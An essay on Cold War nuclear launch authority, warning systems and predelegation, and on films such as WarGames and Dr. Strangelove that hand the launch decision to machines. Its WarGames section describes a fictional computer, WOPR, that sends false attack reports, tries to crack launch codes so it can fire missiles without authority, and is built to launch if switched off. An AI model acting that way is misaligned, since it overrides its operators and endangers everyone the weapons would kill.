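# Cold War automated defence systems and the nuclear launch decision, in fact and in film

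## The Cold War background: who could fire, and what computers did

During the Cold War (late 1940s to 1991), the United States and the Soviet Union both built networks of sensors and computers to watch for nuclear attack and help officers respond to it. The US Air Force's SAGE network, from the late 1950s, combined radar reports on approaching bombers and steered interceptors towards them. Later systems watched for missiles. In the 1980s the Soviet Union added Perimeter, a system meant to allow retaliation after the country's leaders had died. Film-makers usually made one large change when they depicted these machines. In several of the best-known films, the computer itself decides to fire. How far this departs from fact depends on who could order or launch a nuclear weapon and how much of the work machines did. The American side is much better documented because the US government has declassified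 far more of its records than Russia has.

### Deterrence and its weak point

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the other side that it would suffer unbearable damage in return. The threat is credible only if enough of the victim's forces would survive a nuclear attack to retaliate, which is called a second strike.

Missiles left very little time for any of this. One launched from land takes about 30 minutes to fly between the two countries. One launched from a submarine just offshore takes about 10, according to *The Command and Control of Nuclear War* by Ashton Carter (1985), a physicist who later became US defence secretary. *Loose cannons*, by Bruce Blair (2020), a former missile launch officer who became a leading critic of the launch system, gives 10 to 15. Bombers take hours, and their crews can turn back. In 1958 President Eisenhower approved a scheme under which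 armed bombers would fly to "failsafe" points near Soviet territory and circle there until ordered to attack or go home. No such arrangement was possible for missiles because, as the historian William Burr (2001) points out in *Launch on Warning*, nobody can recall them after launch. A mistaken order to bombers leaves some hours to correct it, and the characters in the two nuclear films of 1964, *Dr. Strangelove* and *Fail Safe*, spend those hours trying to do so.

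The people who would order a nuclear launch were less well protected than the weapons, which were in silos and submarines. This led to fear of decapitation, an attack meant to kill or cut off the leaders who could order retaliation. Blair thought that a few dozen warheads, well aimed at command posts and communications, might have left the United States unable to respond at all. The main American remedy was to put commanders in the air. From 1961 Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and the land-based missiles, kept at least one aircraft with a general aboard in the air at all times, under the code name Looking Glass. The president had his own command aircraft, but it waited on a runway, where a submarine's missile could destroy it.

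Carter considered an airborne command post safe from targeting, though not from every effect of nuclear explosions. Blair, who had served as a support officer for Looking Glass, was more pessimistic. He recalled studies predicting that the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion would burn out the aircraft's electronics and leave the pilot unable to steer within minutes. Blair wanted nuclear weapons abolished, and Carter found some public accounts of American weakness lurid, but even Carter expected some uncertainty to remain however good the equipment became. Leaders of the time were afraid enough to act. Blair argues that the United States responded by preparing for launch on warning (firing missiles after sensors report an attack and before any warhead has landed) and by giving officers permission in advance to fire if the president could not.

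### From sensor to silo

Blair set out, minute by minute, the American response to an attack by Russian land-based missiles. His account assumes present-day equipment, but the procedure dates from the 1960s, and satellites that could spot a launch within a minute arrived in the early 1970s.

In the first minute of a missile attack, an infrared satellite detects the hot exhaust of the rising missiles and transmits the data to several warning centres, with no person involved. According to the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, only one of the four main centres during the Cold War received data from every sensor. This was the headquarters of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Computers there processed the reports and automatically passed them on to the other centres.

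People then took over, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* describes how NORAD's command director spoke at once to the sensor sites while officers at the Pentagon opened a conference line with NORAD and SAC. The director told everyone on the line whether the launch threatened North America. In Blair's timeline, the warning teams have until the fourth minute to declare no, medium or high confidence that an attack is under way. If confidence is medium or high, officers contact the president within the next five minutes, and one takes about a minute to explain the threat and the choice of replies. Between the tenth and fifteenth minutes, ground radars detect the missiles in flight and computers update the predicted targets. The president has roughly six minutes to decide and must do so by the seventeenth minute.

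The Pentagon war room next asks the president for a code that proves his identity, turns his choice into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, and sends it directly to the crews. In an underground launch centre, two officers compare the codes in the message with sealed codes from their safe. They enter the number of the chosen war plan, which sets the missiles' targets, then unlock the missiles and turn their keys. The missiles leave their silos between the 22nd and 27th minutes, and the first Russian warheads arrive at about the 27th.

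Machines did the detecting, transmitting and calculating, and took over again once the keys had turned. People judged whether the warning was real, chose the response, checked the order and fired. The whole chain was therefore semi-automatic, meaning that machines carried out most steps but a person had to take at least one. Defence Secretary Harold Brown relied on this point in a 1980 memo to President Jimmy Carter, which Time magazine reported. He wrote that the automated parts might occasionally give misleading signs of attack, but that nobody would take an irreversible step on ambiguous computer data.

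Blair and his crewmate had practised so often that they could fire scores of missiles by reflex, within a minute or two of receiving an order. He thought the rush to launch before impact turned everyone in the chain into "virtual automatons". Counting the human steps shows where a person could stop the process, but it is a poor guide to how much judgement anyone would have time to use.

### Authority, codes and locks

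Launch authority is the recognised right to order the use of a nuclear weapon. For much of the Cold War, different people had this authority and the physical ability to fire the weapons.

In the United States, only the president has the right to order the use of nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons* (Mackenzie Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces the rule to 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, when the army's chief of staff wrote that no more atomic bombs were to be dropped on Japan without the president's express authority. The National Security Council made the rule formal policy in 1948. President Truman meant it as a restraint, because he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop a bomb. Bombs then had no locks, so anyone who had one could set it off. As a safeguard, Truman left them in the custody of a civilian commission.

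The best-known sign of the president's authority is the "Football", a briefcase that a military aide has carried near the president since the Eisenhower years. The National Security Archive's *Bill Clinton-Boris Yeltsin Discussions of the Nuclear Football* (2018) describes its contents as emergency documents, a handbook of strike options and the information a president needs to prove his identity to the Pentagon. There is no button in it. Blair stresses that the military has always held the separate codes that make an order valid to a missile crew. These arrangements were still unsettled in January 1962, when President Kennedy's staff were asking what he should say when he rang the war room and how anyone there would know it was him. In 1997 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, proposed that both countries stop carrying their briefcases. The American diplomat Strobe Talbott replied that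 presidents should keep them "rather than to have the function assigned to a computer somewhere".

The rule on who could fire came before the locks that enforced it. In June 1962 Kennedy's order *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (White House, 1962) committed the government to fitting "permissive links" to all the nuclear weapons stationed with NATO commands, in American as well as allied forces. These devices, later known as permissive action links, keep a weapon inert until someone enters the right code. Officials worried about an ally seizing a weapon and, in a phrase from documents that the National Security Archive published, about "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One".

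A code lock on a missile prevents unauthorised launch only if the crew doesn't have the code. Blair (2015) maintained that until 1977 the crews of Minuteman missiles, the main American land-based type, unlocked them with a code of eight zeros that every crew knew. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reported that the Air Force had told Congress no such code had ever enabled a Minuteman. Blair answered by citing a 1973 Air Force manual that gives eight zeros as the normal setting of the switches, and a launch checklist with no step for entering anything else. He also quoted SAC's official history for 1977, which describes removing the enabling code from the launch centres to end their "independent launch capability". The history is the strongest evidence because, whatever the digits were, the crews had the code beside them, and the lock could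 not have stopped two officers from launching without a valid order. After 1977 crews received the code only with the launch order.

The other safeguard was the two-person rule, which forbade anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or its controls. In a launch centre, both officers must act together, and their joint action counts as only one vote. According to Knight-Boyle, five crews share a group of 50 missiles, and votes from two crews are enough to launch. A single rogue crew therefore cannot fire by the normal procedure, and three crews cannot prevent a launch by refusing. In practice, Blair says, crew members had always slept on duty, and SAC changed the Minuteman codes in 1977 largely to let one officer nap officially, which saved on staff. Submarine crews were the last to lose the ability to launch without outside help, when the Pentagon finished fitting submarines with a coded device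 in 1997.

### Permission in advance

Predelegation is a leader's advance permission for subordinate officers to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. Eisenhower first gave it for air defence, in April 1956, when he allowed commanders to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. He regarded this as far less serious than other uses because the explosions would be high up or out at sea.

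Broader instructions followed in 1959. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) published them with some passages still secret. The instructions let a few top commanders answer a major attack with nuclear weapons if they had no time to consult the president or could not reach him. An attack on large American forces abroad counted as a major attack, even if it was non-nuclear. Eisenhower went over the wording himself and resisted extending the authority to lower-ranking commanders. Giving it to a local commander, he said, "would be getting pretty far out". Commanders had to make every effort to consult the president, as far as the survival of their forces allowed. The National Security Archive notes that those overseas could strike the attacking troops but not Soviet territory, unless the United States was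 also under attack.

Kennedy left the instructions in force, although his adviser McGeorge Bundy warned him that a subordinate who could not reach him "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". President Johnson approved them again in March 1964, then denied during that year's election campaign that any such permission existed. The most alarming version came to light much later. Burr (2012) found, in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, that until October 1968 standing orders called for an all-out strike on both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. The orders applied whichever country was responsible, and even if the attack was conventional or accidental. Burr calls this response "automatic", but officers would have carried it out under orders, and no device would have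 fired the weapons. Johnson's advisers all agreed that the orders had to change, and he replaced them with instructions that allowed a limited reply against the right country and required a conventional reply to a conventional attack.

According to Blair, every president up to Reagan kept some form of predelegation, and senior commanders passed the power on to generals and admirals of about two-star rank, including the one aboard Looking Glass. He says the practice ended in about 1993, under President Clinton. Knight-Boyle dates the last formal permission, which was for air defence, to 1992.

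### Always and never

In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, his testimony to a US Senate committee, the political scientist Peter Feaver (2017) calls the tension behind all these arrangements the always/never dilemma. A country that relies on deterrence must be sure that its weapons will always be usable when the president orders it, even after a devastating attack, because otherwise an enemy has a reason to strike first. It must be equally sure that they will never go off by accident or without authority. Measures that help with one goal tend to hurt the other. Predelegation makes retaliation more certain, but it also makes a confused general more dangerous. Taking the Minuteman code out of the launch centre prevented a rogue crew from firing, but it also prevented a loyal crew from firing if it had lost contact with headquarters.

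Feaver adds that tighter control gives subordinates a stronger reason to get around it, often without their superiors' knowledge. The sleeping missile crews are a small example.

An automatic launcher would be the extreme solution on the "always" side. It could fire after a president's death without any general holding the power to launch in his place. Feaver says engineers could have built one decades ago, but every generation of American leaders has thought the idea "foolhardy in the extreme". His reason is that people, though they bring risks of their own, can also notice that something is wrong. They need time and information to do so, which makes his argument hardest to defend when they have only Blair's six minutes.

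Screenwriters have put the decision in different places.

| Film | The machine's role | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) | Soviet device retaliates automatically | A US general starts the attack; nobody can stop the device |
| *Fail Safe* (1964) | Faulty equipment sends bombers a false attack order | The president, after the error |
| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | Computer controls the US nuclear missiles | The computer |
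| *WarGames* (1983) | Computer replaces the launch crews | Formally the president; the computer tries to fire unaided |
| *The Terminator* (1984) | Defence network controls the weapons | The network |
| *A House of Dynamite* (2025) | Sensors and interceptors deal with one incoming missile | The president |

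## What counts as handing a launch decision to a machine

Writers on nuclear weapons use the word "automatic" loosely. Burr applied it to standing orders that officers would have carried out. Opponents of launch on warning often described it as a decision by computers, although most versions of the plan still required a yes or no from the president. The film *WarGames* begins with a scheme to replace missile crews with a computer that is supposed only to carry out the president's orders. An objection to one of these arrangements may not apply to another.

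### The definition and its neighbours

People delegate the decision to fire to a machine when they set up a weapon to fire once a device detects preset conditions, with no further human choice. A naval mine is the simplest case. Somebody chooses where to lay it and what will trigger it, and it then explodes under whichever ship sets it off, without anyone deciding whether to attack that particular ship.

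Leaders who delegated a nuclear launch would be in the same position. They would still make a decision, but they would be choosing a rule for events they could not yet see. The rule would already have to include anything they wanted to take into account, in a form that sensors could detect.

Predelegation also sets conditions in advance, but under Eisenhower's instructions a general had to judge whether those conditions held, and he could still decide not to fire. He might panic or judge badly, but unlike a device working from the same wording, he could also recognise that an event fit his instructions without being what the president had in mind.

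Decision support covers machines that detect, calculate and display but leave the choice to a person. NORAD's warning computers did this work.

Automatically carrying out a human order does not count as handing the decision to a machine either. Once enough crews have turned their keys, a Minuteman missile flies to its target without help. But people have already chosen to launch by then, and they chose after the warning arrived, knowing what it contained. The timing of the last human choice matters more here than how much is automated afterwards.

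Delegation gives a device the physical ability to fire, but not launch authority. A president who switched on such a device would be using his own authority before there was any attack to consider. A federal judge made much the same point in 1985, in a case described below.

### A scale from reporting to firing

Machines can take over more or less of a decision, and four steps are enough to place most systems.

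| Step | What the machine does | What a person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | Detects an attack and displays the data | Judges the warning, chooses a response and orders it | No launch |
| Recommends | Proposes a response | Approves or refuses it | No launch |
| Acts unless stopped | Fires after a delay | Watches, and may intervene | Launch |
| Acts unstoppably | Fires | Has no means of intervening | Launch |

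Engineers and lawyers describe the same range with two phrases. A human is "in the loop" when the machine reports or recommends and a person must approve each action, and "on the loop" when the machine acts unless the person watching stops it.

The last column marks the boundary of delegation. If the operator is dead, asleep or confused, a machine that only recommends will not launch, but one that acts unless stopped will. Both kinds of machine that fire by default therefore count as delegation, although the kind that gives people a chance to intervene is much less dangerous. The default also determines which half of Feaver's always/never dilemma the system favours. Firing when nobody responds favours "always", and staying silent favours "never".

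The American warning chain sat at the bottom of the scale, because its computers only reported.

A system may operate on a higher step than its manual describes. An operator with two minutes and a single screen has little to go on except what the machine displays, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's report without checking it, makes approval more likely. If the operator always approves the machine's recommendation, the system will launch in the same cases as one that fires without approval. The power to refuse is a safeguard only to the extent that the operator has the time and information to use it.

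### Hard cases

The most important hard case is a system in which the president says yes or no, because it was a real proposal. In *'Launch On Warning': The Pentagon's Computer Game*, Virginia Schaefer (1981), a Boston peace campaigner, described launch on warning as a system that would leave the decision to fire land-based missiles entirely to machines. But she explained that the most frequently discussed version would let the president, or someone acting for him, say yes or no to a strike on cities. By the definition above, this version is not delegation, because nothing happens without a yes.

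Schaefer thought the veto nearly useless because there would be too little time for a technically informed decision, and certainly too little for a politically informed one. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, had complained in 1969 that the plan left room only for a "preprogrammed President". Some people inside the government shared the worry. One of the documents on launch under attack collected by the National Security Archive (2019) includes the observation that a president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes, but that policy should not force him to.

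Schaefer also quoted the science writer Nigel Calder, who thought a president might refuse to act until warheads began exploding, even on overwhelming electronic evidence. She called this inhibition human wisdom and noted that it would defeat the purpose of launching early. This is hard to reconcile with her view of the veto. If planners had to worry that a president would refuse, his refusal was a real power, though he was in a bad position to know when to use it. A president who can only say yes or no is still in the loop, and the reasonable complaint is that he has no time to think.

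Weapons experts disagreed about whether launch on warning was worth the risk. Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the government on weapons, considered it a necessary deterrent to a Soviet first strike. He wanted none of the missiles aimed at Soviet missiles, so that the system could not be used for a surprise attack, and he proposed elaborate safeguards. He acknowledged and accepted the remaining chance of error. William Perry, who had directed Pentagon research under President Carter and was an enthusiast for military electronics, said he could not discuss the option "without breaking into tears". He thought it amounted to giving away the decision to start a world war.

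A 1979 report from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, raised a different objection, that launching under attack would "give the Soviets control over when our ICBM force was used". This objection applies even more strongly to full delegation, because once a rule fixes the conditions for firing, anyone who can produce or convincingly imitate those conditions can set off the weapons, and an accidental imitation can do the same.

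Randall Forsberg, who directed a disarmament research institute, told Schaefer that the United States would never adopt a totally automated system. She expected smoothly interlocking procedures for evaluating a warning and responding to it, which would allow a launch under attack in some circumstances. Blair's minute-by-minute timeline closely matches her prediction. Schaefer suspected that launch on warning need not be all or nothing, and might already be "creeping up on us". Both can be right, because the president still made the decision but the procedures around it left him about six minutes.

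A bomber presents another kind of hard case. Suppose a crew has orders to attack a city, and their aircraft carries a device that will release and detonate the bombs if the crew are disabled on the way. On a strict reading this is delegation, because a device fires a weapon when a preset condition is met. But people had already decided to attack, in a war they knew had begun. The device would determine only where the bombs went off, and whether they did so once the crew could no longer turn back. Those are serious things to leave to a machine, but much less serious than the decision to go to war. It helps to ask which decision has been delegated, as well as whether one has.

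In *Fail Safe*, by contrast, faulty equipment sends American bombers an order to attack, and the crews obey because it looks genuine. Nobody in the film gave the equipment a rule for starting a war, so nobody delegated the decision to it. Keeping humans in the loop gives no protection against a fault that produces an order they believe is real.

### Johnson v. Weinberger

Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, sued Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, over launch on warning, with the support of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. A district judge dismissed the case in 1984 because, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985), it raised "political issues" that courts were not competent to decide. Johnson appealed, and three judges of the federal appeals court in San Francisco heard the argument on 10 July 1985. The transcript, the Ninth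 Circuit's *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985), is an unusually direct public discussion of whether a president may let a computer start a nuclear war.

Johnson's complaint defined a launch-on-warning capability as any set of procedures that might lead to the retaliatory launch of nuclear missiles after an electronic warning of a missile attack but before anyone had conclusively confirmed that hostilities had begun with the country presumed responsible. His lawyer, Claudia Brisson, explained that hostilities meant actual fighting, with guns or nuclear warheads. The complaint therefore applied only in peacetime, and she told the court that Johnson had no objection if a war was already going on.

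This definition does not require a computer to make the decision. It would cover a launch that the president ordered after ten minutes on the telephone with his generals, provided no warhead had yet landed. Johnson had defined launch on warning, and it was a further allegation that this would delegate the decision to a machine. Brisson based two claims on the definition, and one depended on this difference much more than the other.

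One argument against launch on warning was that it took away Congress's power to declare war, because missiles fired in response to electronic signals, perhaps mistaken ones, would start a nuclear war without a declaration. This argument would apply whether a president or a computer gave the order.

The other claim was that the policy gave the president's power to a computer. The constitution makes the president commander in chief, and Brisson argued that he could not hand over the discretion that came with the post. A judge asked whether Congress could make the policy lawful by approving it. She answered that approval would remove the objection about declaring war but not the one about the commander in chief, so on her theory even Congress and the president acting together could not lawfully let a machine decide.

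Johnson wanted only a declaration that the policy was unconstitutional. He relied on public information and did not plan to call military witnesses to describe their orders. Brisson suggested that after such a declaration, members of the armed forces might come forward with evidence, and an injunction might follow.

Johnson did not propose to prove any procedures or orders, and the judges quickly found this gap in the plan. One asked whether the complaint alleged that the capability existed or only that the government was spending money to develop it. Brisson first answered that it was "openly threatened and certainly possible". Pressed further, she said that the equipment existed and the rest was a matter of procedures and orders, and she conceded that the complaint might need amending.

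John Penrose, for the government, opened by saying that the issue was whether judges should deal with launch on warning at all, not whether it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the 1857 ruling that Black Americans could not be citizens. He relied on *Baker v. Carr*, a 1962 Supreme Court case that lists the signs of a "political question", one the constitution leaves to the elected branches. He argued that military and diplomatic affairs belonged to Congress and the president, and that courts had no workable standard for deciding such a case.

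Penrose also argued that the president may commit forces to limited conflicts without a declaration of war. A judge asked whether launching a nuclear missile would be a limited military action. Penrose said he thought it would be limited in time. "It would be very limited in time for everyone," the judge replied. When Penrose argued that Congress had approved the capability by paying for it, the judge replied that paying for something did not count as approving it.

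One of the judges then put Johnson's case better than his own lawyer had. If a computer would decide whether to strike, with no human involved, then installing it was itself a decision to fight a nuclear war if certain things happened, and so in effect a declaration of war made in advance and without Congress. Penrose replied that he was not sure this was the plaintiff's theory. The judge's reasoning is sound, but only if no human would be involved. Like the definition of delegation, it places the human choice at the moment when someone sets the rule.

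Another line of questioning went against Johnson. A judge asked Penrose to suppose that foreign bombers were over American soil at about the time of Pearl Harbor. Would the president have to wait for Congress before sending up interceptors or bombing the airfield the planes had come from? Penrose thought not, and the judge plainly agreed. The judge conceded that missiles were different because they could arrive within minutes, leaving little time for human judgement. He said that a machine might err and the country might respond to an attack that had never happened. "In short, we'll start the war rather than defend ourselves," he said. He still thought that having the technology to respond would be a powerful deterrent.

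Penrose made the same point using the example of a missile launched from a submarine off Washington, which he said might arrive in three minutes this year and in 90 seconds the next. Those figures are far below the ten minutes or so that Carter gave for an offshore submarine, but the argument does not depend on them. If the constitution forbade any quick response, an enemy could plan a decapitation strike knowing that the law would delay the reply. Johnson's side had no good answer in the hearing, except the claim that an accidental war was the greater danger.

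Brisson also narrowed the case when she agreed, under questioning, that it mattered whether the missiles were meant to intercept an attack or to hit another country. The complaint concerned only retaliatory missiles, which excluded defensive weapons such as the "Star Wars" missile defence that Reagan had proposed. Johnson objected to computers starting wars, not to computers firing weapons as such. This is a sensible place for a legal line, because an interceptor fired by mistake would usually do far less harm than a missile fired at a city. But it does not cover a good deal of automation, and some American interceptors had carried nuclear warheads.

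In November 1985 the appeals court upheld the dismissal on new grounds. According to the Los Angeles Times, the judges found no evidence that the government had officially adopted a launch-on-warning policy, and federal courts may not give "advisory" opinions on questions that have not arisen. The court did not rule on the district judge's view that the subject was beyond its competence, or on whether a president could lawfully delegate a launch to a machine.

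Documents that later became public support the court on the narrow point of fact. The National Security Archive describes a Reagan directive, NSDD 13, under which the United States was not to rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner". It also required that Soviet planners remain strongly uncertain about how the country would respond. Johnson was therefore right that his government was deliberately keeping the possibility alive, but wrong to suppose that a computer had the last word, since officials who can always revoke a commitment still make the decision. Because the government kept its response uncertain, Johnson also had no adopted policy to show a judge.

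A second case came before the same court in 1988. Judge Beezer wrote at the start of his opinion that the complaint now concerned the "implementation" of strategic policy, specifically launch on warning. It was therefore aimed at the gap that had caused the first case to fail. No American court has held launch on warning unconstitutional, and presidents still have the option.

### *WarGames* and the men in the silos

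*WarGames* reached cinemas in June 1983, a year before the district judge dismissed Johnson's first suit. It opens in an underground launch centre, where two Air Force officers receive what appears to be a valid order to fire. The commander wants to speak to someone before he kills millions of people. His deputy draws a pistol and tells him to turn his key, but he does not. The order was a drill. Free Press Houston's *War Games* (2007) repeats the film's figure that 22 per cent of the crews failed to launch.

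John McKittrick, the engineer in charge of NORAD's computers, takes this as proof that people are the weak part of the system. He wants to take the men out of the loop and connect the missiles to a computer called WOPR (War Operation Plan Response), which runs simulated wars and learns from them. His argument is the "always" half of the always/never dilemma. A deterrent is weaker if a fifth of its operators will not use it, and an enemy who knew about the refusals might be tempted to strike.

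General Jack Beringer, who commands NORAD in the film, disagrees and wants to keep his men. The screenwriters, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, modelled him on James Hartinger, then the commander of NORAD. In Wired's *WarGames* (2008), an oral history of the film, Lasker recalled that Hartinger took them to a bar after their tour of the base. They had summed up their script's message as "machines are taking over", and Hartinger heartily agreed. "I sleep well at night knowing I'm in charge," he told them. Beringer has a similar line about the men in the silos.

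Hartinger was in charge of the warning, and SAC controlled the missiles. The film merges the two roles, so one machine both detects an attack and fires the missiles. The plot depends on this combination, which is the least realistic thing about the film's NORAD.

McKittrick's 22 per cent refusal rate would have mattered less in the real force than he supposes. Under the voting rule Knight-Boyle describes, two crews out of five are enough to launch. If each crew independently had a 22 per cent chance of refusing, four or more of the five would refuse, and so block the launch, only about once in a hundred times. The Air Force could therefore have tolerated many reluctant officers without a computer.

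The same calculation weakens the case for relying on refusal as the main safeguard. Those crews would also launch 99 times in a hundred if they received a false order that looked valid. Individual conscience stops a launch only if many crews doubt the order at once, for instance because they all have the same reason to think it false. Blair, who once received a real order around midnight to prepare his Minutemen for firing, doubted that the procedures allowed much thought.

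*Dr. Strangelove* had already shown how a conscientious check can fail. When the attack order reaches Major Kong's B-52, he suspects a joke, checks that his crew have the right day's code and asks the base for confirmation. The bombardier wonders whether the order is a loyalty test to see who would go. Kong dismisses the idea, reasoning that nobody has ever received the go code before and that his general would not have sent this plan unless the Soviets had already hit Washington. Each step of his reasoning is sensible, but his conclusion is wrong. Unlike the commander in *WarGames*, who refuses an order that is only a test, Kong's crew persuade themselves to obey one that no president has given.

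On these figures, refusal is a poor safeguard, but crews are also useful because they can receive a second message. If the president's staff or the general at NORAD discover a mistake after the first order has gone out, they can still tell the crews to stop, as long as the keys are unturned. McKittrick removes this safeguard.

Under McKittrick's scheme, the president would still give the launch order and the computer would carry it out in place of the crews, so formally the decision is not delegated. But when McKittrick complains that the men may not turn their keys when the computers tell them to, a visiting official corrects him, saying he must mean when the president tells them to. McKittrick replies that the president would probably follow the computer's war plan anyway. The computer would then recommend the plan as well as execute it. The president's approval would be the only step left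 to a human, and he would base it only on what the computer showed him.

### A game that looks like an attack

The crisis begins when David Lightman, a teenager looking for unreleased computer games, connects to WOPR by telephone without knowing what it is. He guesses a password left by its designer, Stephen Falken, chooses a game called Global Thermonuclear War and plays the Soviet side. NORAD's screens show incoming missiles. The staff discover that the attack is a simulation, much as the real NORAD did in November 1979 when a training program ran on its warning computers. Lightman hangs up, but the computer keeps playing. It feeds NORAD false reports of Soviet bombers and submarines, and the general raises the alert level.

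In *WarGames*, when Lightman asks whether this is a game or real, the computer replies, "What's the difference?" Movie Mistakes reproduces the exchange, along with Falken's later explanation that he built the machine to practise nuclear war without destroying anyone, so that computers could learn from mistakes people could not risk making. In *Is this a game, or is it real?*, Mandel places the film in the history of computer games and credits it with anticipating how they would blur game and world, and with raising the question of whether the distinction matters.

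The difference between a simulated attack and a real one matters a great deal for a launch system, and the computer's answer shows why delegation is risky even when nothing breaks. A machine that fires when preset conditions hold can test only the data it receives, and a good simulation can produce exactly the same data as a real attack. The designer must either build in a way to find out whether there are missiles in the sky or leave that to a person who can telephone to check.

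Roger Ebert opened his review of *WarGames* (1983) with an example from his word processor. He asked for a line 100 characters wide. The program read only the first two digits, took the number as 10 and rejected the request because the margin was too narrow. He then asked for 10, and the program accepted it. Computers, he wrote, follow their programs "to illogical conclusions". The program had a check for absurd widths, but it applied the check to the wrong number the first time and let an absurd width through the second time. WOPR has the same kind of fault. It thoroughly carries out its task of winning a war, but it has not been given the information that this war is imaginary.

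The people in the film get the first half of the problem right. The computer simulates a full Soviet strike, and Beringer prepares to retaliate. Falken, whom Lightman has brought out of hiding, persuades him to wait until the warheads are due to land. When that time passes, the bases that should have been destroyed answer their telephones. This is almost exactly the standard in Johnson's complaint, which is that no one should retaliate before someone has confirmed that hostilities have begun. Waiting works in the film because the attack is false. In a real attack, Beringer would have lost the bases and perhaps the missiles, the loss that advocates of launch on warning were trying to avoid.

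The machine does not accept the result and begins trying combinations to find the launch codes, so that it can fire the missiles itself. Nobody gave it the authority to do so, but it will be physically able to as soon as it finds the codes, because the crews who would have needed to turn the keys are gone.

Switching off the computer would not help either, because the missiles in their silos are set to launch if it goes down, on the assumption that an attack has destroyed NORAD. McKittrick's system therefore does delegate the launch decision, through a feature that nobody mentioned when he was arguing about reluctant crews. Once a device detects a preset condition, silence from headquarters, the missiles fire with no further human choice. The designers presumably added the feature so that an enemy could not disarm the country by destroying one mountain. Garrett Gross, a security specialist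 who discussed the film with IT Brew, attributes autonomous disasters, in films and in reality, to a failure to think through the worst cases. In this case, the designers had thought hard about one worst case but overlooked the possibility that the computer itself might need to be stopped.

In *WarGames*, Falken and Lightman stop WOPR from starting a nuclear war by making it play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games have no winner. It then runs through its war plans, finds that none of them has a winner either, and stops trying to launch the missiles. Falken had tried for years to teach it futility and failed. If crews had still been in the silos, General Beringer could have phoned them and told them not to launch.

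## Automatic retaliation as a threat: the doomsday machine in Dr. Strangelove

In *WarGames*, engineers replace the missile crews because some of them might disobey the president. An older worry was that the president himself might see no point in ordering retaliation once his country lay in ruins, and that an enemy who expected this might risk an attack. The most extreme answer is a doomsday machine, a device that would destroy everyone automatically if an enemy crossed a stated line. The best-known example is in Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove*, but strategists had published detailed criticism of the idea four years before the film came out.

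### The argument for a machine nobody can stop

In his teaching notes on the film, Dan Lindley (2009), a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, argues that a country that has just suffered a nuclear attack has little or nothing to gain by retaliating. Deterrence has already failed, and firing back risks further strikes and more fallout.

1. After a devastating attack, retaliation would do the victim no good.
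2. An enemy who understands this may expect the victim's leaders to hold back.
3. If he does expect it, their threat will not deter him, however many of their weapons would survive.
4. A machine that fires by itself, and that nobody can stop, will carry out the threat even when doing so no longer makes sense.
5. An enemy who knows about the machine will therefore expect retaliation, and will not attack.

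Strategists call a machine that retaliates automatically a commitment device, a step that makes a threat believable by removing one's freedom not to carry it out. In the film, Dr. Strangelove, the president's scientific adviser, praises the machine's "automated and irrevocable decision-making process which rules out human meddling".

The claim that retaliation gains nothing is open to dispute. A country that fires back might destroy weapons the enemy has held in reserve, and its leaders might want revenge even if it helped no one. Officers might also follow orders written before the war, as American commanders would have done until 1968 if the president had died in an attack. An attacker would have to be confident that neither the leaders nor the officers would fire back.

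Leaders may also fail to retaliate because they are dead or cut off. The Soviet Union built Perimeter in response to this danger, and according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019), the system still needed three officers in a bunker to act. The doomsday machine mainly addresses the case where a government could retaliate but would have no reason to.

Lindley names two ways to make an irrational threat believable: making retaliation automatic, and introducing illogic and uncertainty. In books published in 1960, Herman Kahn described and rejected a fully automatic machine, and Thomas Schelling worked out how a threat could rely on chance.

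### Kahn's machine and why he rejected it

In *On Thermonuclear War*, the RAND nuclear strategist Herman Kahn asked readers to assume that $10 billion would buy a device whose only function was to destroy all human life. Its owners might bury it thousands of feet underground, out of an enemy's reach, and connect it to a computer that received data from hundreds of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set off the device. Air Force Magazine reprinted the passage as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014).

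A doomsday machine would be easier to build than a usable arsenal because nobody has to deliver the bombs. In dialogue reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, Strangelove tells a sceptical general that there is no limit to the size of a bomb one merely wants to bury, and that even the smallest nuclear power could afford the technology.

Kahn thought that, coding errors aside, the machine seemed the "ideal" way to deter a direct attack on the United States. If the Soviet premier ordered an attack, the machine would automatically kill him and his whole population. Kahn then asked whether it could also prevent lesser offences, such as an invasion of an ally or a minor provocation. He imagined a "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine", with a computer supplied with extensive information about world affairs. The United States would write a detailed criminal code for the Soviet Union, listing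 every forbidden act, and announce that the computer would blow up the world if it detected a violation.

Kahn objected that the Soviets would hurry to build their own machine and publish their own code. The two codes would almost certainly conflict, because each would probably open by forbidding the other side to build a doomsday machine. He added that many people would find building such a machine more provocative than anything short of an attack, and some would find it worse than an attack.

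Kahn's central objection to the doomsday machine was that it could not be controlled. According to the Hudson Institute, the research organisation he helped to found in 1961, he wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. A doomsday machine does very well on the first few criteria and fails on the last. Kahn wrote that it makes deterrence as likely as possible to work, but that one must still consider what happens if deterrence fails, because the machine then kills too many people "and kills them too automatically".

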